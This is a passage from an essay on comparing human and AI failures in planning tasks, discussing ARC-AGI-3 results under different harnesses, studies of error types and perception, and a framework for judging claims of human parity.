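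| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 99.9% in two months, but the model and the harness both changed. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objected to this. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations, the model's score tripled. It completed all six levels of cd82, while no leading model had got past the first in the leaderboard runs.

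Chollet accepted part of the objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now also tests models with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that a model's developer provides.

GPT-6 Astra's score depended far more on the harness than on the reasoning effort setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on the effort setting. With the Provider Adapter, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, and the lowest score came from a run with effort set to "none".

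The Provider Adapter is probably the fairer choice for a comparison with people, who don't forget their thoughts after every move. To match the standard harness, an evaluator would have to replace the human player after each turn with someone who knew only what the last player had written down. The Provider Adapter still doesn't match human memory exactly, because participants had no scratch pad and a model can keep coordinates more precisely than most people can remember them.

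The claim that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels comes from the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%. The 99.9% score comes from a run at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort, the model used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline. Once a leading model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they finished.

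Scores on the public games are even higher. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a harness in which a model can write a program that simulates the game, test it against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With this harness, Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels in 6,641 actions, 61% fewer than the total of the human baselines, and matched or beat the best human recording on every game. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol also scored 100%, for about $31 in computing. However, harness designers can study the public games, and the technical report warns against treating scores on them as evidence of progress.

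Smaller systems still score well below 100% on the hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The winning entry scored 72.56% in the final results, according to Faisal.

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can model unfamiliar worlds.

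A model that scores 100% leaves almost no failures to compare with people's, so results from the standard harness are more useful here. GPT-6 Astra completed only 12 of the 25 public games with that harness, and people failed to finish 197 of their 342 attempts at the same games. An evaluator could test whether the model and people found the same games hard, but with only 25 games, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.75.

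### Errors on the way to winning

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing people's and models' errors. It analyses 144 completed games from 64 people, recruited through Prolific, who played public games while thinking aloud, with up to an hour per game. For models, it uses published recordings of 119 completed games, played by versions of Claude and GPT in three harnesses built by other researchers.

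| | People, 144 games | Models, 119 games |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at a goal or subgoal | 1,002 (7.0 per game) | 822 (6.9 per game) |
| Slips in carrying out an action | 136 (0.9 per game) | 7 (0.06 per game) |
| False beliefs about the rules | 15 (0.1 per game) | 593 (5.0 per game) |
| Times the player admitted not understanding a rule | 79 (0.5 per game) | 29 (0.2 per game) |

People and models had almost the same number of failed attempts per game, and both recovered from about nine in ten. But people averaged about 950 actions per game, compared with 400 across all 250 model recordings in the study, which include unfinished games. Models therefore probably failed more often per action. The two groups also played different mixes of games, since people appear in the data more often for games they tended to finish.

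People made about one slip per 1,000 actions, a much higher rate than models. Typically, a player clicked just outside a button, then noticed the mistake and corrected it. Models specify their clicks as coordinates, so they don't make motor errors like this. Their low slip rate is little evidence that they carry out long plans more reliably than people, because a model that loses track of the game may state the wrong action and then perform it as stated.

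The largest difference is in false beliefs. Models accepted 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and people only 15, and each group later corrected about three quarters of its own. Much of this difference could come from how each group expresses its beliefs. Models write theirs as code and detailed notes, which are easy to check. One model recorded that an enemy repeated its route every eight moves. A person described an enemy in the same game as following the player's path, without saying how far behind it was. The model's statement would be wrong if the route actually repeated every nine moves, but the person's is too vague to contain that kind of error. Half of the human recordings contained incomplete descriptions like this, compared with 14% of the model recordings.

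People may also hold false beliefs that they never put into words. Liu and colleagues counted a belief as false only if the player had accepted it, and someone who mutters "maybe it's the blue one" hasn't clearly accepted anything. To compare people and models fairly, an evaluator could stop both at the same points and ask them to predict what a particular action will do. Wrong predictions would count equally, however the player phrased the belief behind them.

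This study makes some of the spring models' failures look less alien. People compared the games with ones they knew in 26% of recordings, and models did so in 22%. One player took an object in bp35 for a teleport pipe from Super Mario, tried it and dropped the idea. The spring models' analogies were harmful because the models kept acting on them.

The study can't show how often people and models give up such ideas in general. It includes only completed games, so players who never escaped a false belief are missing from both groups. The selection also differs between the groups. Lehmann and colleagues report that the developers of Schema, one of the three harnesses, had replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better recording.

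GPT-5.6 Sol assigned most of the labels, although some of the recordings it labelled were of the same model playing. People checked 100 labels for when a player recognised a rule and found 97 correct. They also checked 30 labels for the purpose of an action and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small the true accuracy could be as low as 89%. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the error labels, which are the ones in the table. Occasional labelling mistakes can't explain a ratio as large as 593 to 15, but they could easily hide a modest difference in failed attempts.

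One measure that comes closer to planning is how many more actions players took to complete a level after showing that they understood all its main rules. People took 95 on average, and models with harnesses took 49. This suggests that models also used rules they already knew more efficiently. However, only 228 of the 1,057 levels people completed had enough evidence to include, and people were told to explain their thinking in detail, not to play efficiently.

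### Is the problem perception?

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, November 2026) argues that models lose points because they misread the board, and that their planning is good enough. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20 with the board shown in different ways. Given only numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 12 with a picture and a description of the layout. When it could also run code, it finished in 6, compared with a human baseline of about 10.

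This is a good reason to give models a picture when people get one. But Banwait ran each condition only once, with one older model on an introductory level. In a second test, on a harder level, the model failed with pictures alone and won in 6 actions after reading a briefing that explained what the objects were and how the rules worked. With the briefing, the model didn't have to explore and learn the rules either.

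Banwait also attributes 72% of the lost score on games where the system got stuck to "perceptual misinduction", which the paper defines as a wrong belief about what an object is or does. This category would include a player who sees a switch correctly but misunderstands what it does, which most people would call a failure to learn the rules.

Banwait's own system is some of the best evidence against the argument. Adding the description of the board raised its score on the public games only from 59.4% to 63.5%, with one run of each version. On the competition's hidden games, it scored 16.53% with all its perception tools switched on. Frieder's system, which builds on the same open model and ran on the same type of processor for the same nine hours, scored 75.56%. It tests ideas about the rules in short sequences of actions and saves what it learns in files. Frieder also trained the model further,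 so better record-keeping can't explain the whole difference, but poor perception clearly wasn't what limited the model to 16.53%.

Other results point to memory and planning. Astra's two harnesses differ in what the model can carry forward, and this difference alone raised its score at maximum effort from 62.7% to 98.6%. In the recordings that Liu and colleagues examined, Astra later lost track of 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised with the standard harness, but only 4 of 132 with the Provider Adapter.

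In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed parts of their harness one at a time while Claude Opus 4.8 played ten of the hardest public games. The model scored 72.9% with the full harness, 59.2% without the planning tools, and 52.4% without the step that stops a plan when something unexpected happens. In one ls20 level, the model planned badly without the planning tools, needing 233 actions instead of 65, even though its program of the rules correctly reproduced all 252 moves so far.

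So a model can fail because it misreads the board before it starts planning, especially when the board arrives as a list of numbers. But perception errors don't explain most of the gap between strong and weak systems on this benchmark. To find out which ability is failing, an evaluator could give people and models the same picture and a full explanation of the rules, then compare the number of actions each takes with the shortest solution. Any extra actions would mostly reflect problems with planning or execution.

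### Which claims of human parity hold up

The results are evidence that GPT-6 Astra, with its developer's memory features, usually completes levels of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person who completes them. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% on the official test is further evidence that the best models can do this. Most participants didn't finish most of the public games, so these models are very likely better than the typical participant at finishing such games within half an hour.

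The results don't support the same claim under every harness. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in the standard harness, scores 81.2%, but this doesn't prove it is worse than the average person. The average person wouldn't score 100% either, and ARC Prize has released individual human recordings only for the easier public games.

Most games had only 10 to 15 human players, too few to support a claim that models surpass the best people. Opus 5's results against the best human recordings are impressive, but they come from public games played with a harness designed for the benchmark.

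The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence that current models can plan than the low scores of spring 2026 were that earlier models couldn't. A model can fail because it misread the board, misunderstood a rule or forgot what it had learned, even if it plans well. But a model that completes whole games in half as many actions as people must be planning reasonably well, at least for puzzles of this size.

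There is no good evidence yet that models fail in the same ways as people on these games. People and models had a similar number of failed attempts, but that comparison covers only games that both eventually won, and nobody has matched the attempts by game, level or cause.

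## Deciding what a difference from people means for a capability claim

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a model fails in the same ways as people. Some think only results count, some worry that unfamiliar failures make a model hard to predict, and others suspect that many apparent differences come from testing people and models under different conditions. Part of the disagreement goes away once researchers specify whether a claim covers one test, a range of problems, problems nobody has tried yet, or the method the model uses.

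### A calculator doesn't err like a person

A calculator shouldn't forget to carry the one just because people sometimes do. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, applies this standard to artificial general intelligence, a hoped-for AI that could handle most kinds of intellectual work. He wants it to combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers. He says that when people fail the Tower of Hanoi, it is often because they lack memory, and that this doesn't excuse the same failure in a machine with gigabytes of memory.

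This standard for a machine worth relying on is higher than human level. A model that failed at eight disks as often as people do would match them on that puzzle and still fall short of Marcus's standard. Even with gigabytes of storage, a model may also use the wrong line of its own working.

Burnell and colleagues have a different reason for measuring what a system achieves rather than how it does so. Some parts of human cognition may not matter for AI, and AI systems may have processes that people lack. But the researchers also count a system's usual problem-solving strategies among the traits that affect its safety and reliability, and want evaluators to measure these separately. They add that anyone deploying a system for a particular job must test it on that job.

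### How well people predict a model's failures

If a colleague can solve nine-move puzzles, you can expect them to solve three-move ones. People seem to reason about AI in the same way. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people draw strong conclusions from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy and its successes on tasks that humans find hard. This can lead them to make poor decisions about using it, since a system that fails easy tasks may still do well overall. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer on average to people's choices than to the model's, although predicting a choice isn't the same as predicting a failure.

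Wrong expectations can make a more capable model less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic questions, and it is always right. If the user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it is right only 67% of the time.

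To measure such expectations, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements. Each person estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers used these data to estimate what people would expect of eight real models, and scored each expectation with

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's estimate that it will be right, and α is how much a wrong answer counts relative to a right one. Someone with these priorities should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

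GPT-4's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was the highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But at the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, so the ranking means little. The score at that threshold is almost entirely people's average doubt about questions the model gets wrong, so a score of 0.38 means they would give the model about a 62% chance of answering them correctly. People were overconfident about all eight models, which are now long out of date.

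Human difficulty is still a poor guide to newer models' failures, at least on some questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 short questions meant to be easy for people. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. However, the researchers kept only questions that at least one older model had failed, so the negative correlation may not hold for ordinary questions. Few of the exam's questions resemble planning puzzles.

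The questions came in families of four close variants, which differed in details such as names or layout. When one of the top 12 models made errors in a family, it usually made them on only one of the four variants. A model's failure on one variant is therefore weak evidence that it will fail another.

Even so, people may be able to work with an unfamiliar pattern of failure if it is easy to learn. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 adults an AI tool that got one, three or five of ten diagrams wrong, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors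 on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Both patterns were also fairly easy to notice. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people mainly need a clear idea of where a tool fails. Calculators are very unlike people, but users know what to expect from them. This example also supports the view that predictability matters, as long as a tool can be predictable without being humanlike.

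Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that teaching people a model's failure patterns helped them anticipate its failures, but did not find that it made people and the model more accurate together. They consider a pattern worth teaching if it covers a large share of the model's errors and if wrong answers are common within it. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems, they looked for types of problem on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such types, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. As models improve, users may have fewer patterns to learn.

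### When the test creates the difference

Some apparent differences disappear when people and models take the test under fairer conditions. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that such comparisons should separate what a system knows (competence) from what it does (performance), as developmental psychologists do. Infants have poor motor control, so they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which shows that they do know something about it.

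A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference in ability.

Firestone says researchers can make a comparison fairer by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. In one experiment, people saw meaningless patterns that an image classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When they had to choose from the classifier's own labels, they agreed with it more often than chance. The text-box version of the Tower of Hanoi suggested earlier would similarly give people machine limits on a planning task.

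Andrew Lampinen's study of nested sentences, described in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* by Millière and Rathkopf, shows how such changes can reverse a conclusion. Earlier researchers had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with clauses inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had faced.

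Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. Apart from unequal instructions, a model may fail despite having the ability because it has too little room to reason, or because one process in the network interferes with another. Kelly and colleagues may have found an example of interference. In 8% of wrong answers, models answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different. Reciting the usual Tower of Hanoi solution when the puzzle starts from an unusual position is a similar mistake.

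Evaluators could misuse this argument to excuse any failure. If a model chooses good moves only when a harness keeps track of the board, one evaluator might say the model can plan but needs help with tracking. Another might say looking ahead means imagining future positions, so tracking them is part of planning. Both definitions of planning are reasonable, but an evaluator has to choose one before seeing the results and apply it to people too.

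Millière and Rathkopf also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method can't be general if it differs from the human one. A network that had learned a general procedure for addition would be competent at it even if no person adds that way, whereas one that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be, because it would fail on sums outside the table.

Evaluators who overestimate people can also expect too much of models. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while ignoring people's slips. The strictest score in *Humanity's First Exam* could invite the same mistake. It requires 16 correct answers out of 16, four for each variant in a family, and GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this for 92.4% of families. The human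 participants answered only one version of each question, and they were right 90.8% of the time after the researchers removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved. If human errors were random, a person would get 16 out of 16 only 21% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on certain questions, which would raise that figure, but nobody knows whether people would beat the model.

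### Same score, alien errors

Suppose people and a model each solve 78% of a set of Tower of London problems. People mostly fail on problems with traps, while the model mostly fails when the tall rod is on the left, which doesn't affect how well people do.

If only results count, the model and people are equal on this test. The model's failures would surprise a new user, but a user who knew about them could easily avoid them by flipping the puzzle so that the tall rod is on the right. People's trouble with traps is more familiar and harder to fix. The evaluator should also flip the problems and retest the model. If the failures disappear, they came from how the test presented the board, and the model may plan better than people.

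### Lower score, humanlike errors

Now suppose the model solves 60% of the problems and people solve 78%, but both have trouble with the half that contain a trap.

| | Without traps | With traps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Model | 95% | 25% | 60% |

The model is clearly below human level on the whole test, even though its errors are humanlike. But it scores as well as people on problems without traps, so a model with a lower overall score can still match people on some of the problems. A supervisor who knows where beginners go wrong will also have a good idea of which problems not to give the model.

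People may give the model too much credit by taking its humanlike mistakes as evidence that it thinks as they do. It could make the same mistakes for a different reason.

### Higher score, rare but severe errors

A model can fail less often than people and still do more damage. If failures of type k occur with probability pₖ and cost cₖ, the expected cost per plan is

C = Σ pₖcₖ.

A hypothetical company plans deliveries of refrigerated food. A detour costs it $50, and a plan that leaves a load without cooling costs it $2,000.

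| Per 1,000 plans | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Detours | 79 | 15 |
| Spoiled loads | 1 | 5 |
| All failures | 80 | 20 |
| Total cost | $5,950 | $10,750 |

The model fails a quarter as often as people but costs nearly twice as much. It would be cheaper only if a spoiled load cost less than $800. A claim based on the success rate alone would be true but a bad reason to replace the people.

An ordinary test could easily miss the problem. There is a 61% chance that the model won't spoil any loads in 100 plans, and the company would need about 600 plans for a 95% chance of seeing at least one spoiled load. People's worst failures are even rarer in this example, so a baseline of 50 human plans would have a 95% chance of including none. Both groups therefore need large samples, or tests that concentrate on situations where severe failures are likely.

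Knowing where failures occur can be worth more than reducing their number. Suppose four of the five spoiled loads come from the 10% of plans that involve an overnight stop, and all other failures are evenly spread. If people handle those plans and the model does the rest, the expected cost falls to $3,270 per 1,000 plans, less than for either alone. The company saves money because people are better at the plans where the model's failures cost the most, so the model's failures don't have to resemble people's.

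### What each profile permits

The evidence can support four different claims.

| Claim | What it requires | Do alien failures rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on this test | Overall success rates within a margin set in advance, under comparable conditions | No |
| Equal over a stated range | Success rates within the margin at each level of difficulty and for each type of problem | Only if they make the rates differ within the range |
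| Likely to extend beyond the range | A forecast for new or harder problems that later tests confirm | No, if the evaluator understands when they occur |
| Working in the same way | Similar failures, and similar responses when the evaluator changes the task | Usually, unless the test conditions caused them |

Even the weakest claim takes a lot of data. Small studies often miss real differences, so finding no significant difference isn't enough to support it. To have an 80% chance of showing that two success rates near 78% are within five points of each other, an evaluator would need about 1,200 independent results from people and as many from the model, assuming the true rates are identical. If failures differ in severity, the evaluator should also state whether the claim is about how many failures occur or how much harm they cause.

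Two solvers can get the same total score on a test without performing equally well at every level of difficulty. Solvers A and B from the first example had the same total but performed differently on the easiest and hardest puzzles.

To claim that the result extends beyond the original puzzles, the evaluator should write down a forecast before testing, for example that the model will solve 40% to 60% of puzzles two moves deeper than any in the original set. The test should also include close variants of the original puzzles, because models often failed only one version of a question. To claim that the model will keep up with people, the evaluator must give people the harder test too. A humanlike profile can suggest a forecast, but a model with a general method that no person uses may generalize further than one that shares people's limits.

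The claim that a model works the way people do is separate from the other three. The low-scoring model in the second case might plan as people do, only less well, while a model that beats everyone might use a different method. Neither finding would change how many problems the model solves. Such findings matter to a psychologist who wants to use the model to study human planning, or to an evaluator who wants to predict the model's failures from what is known about people.
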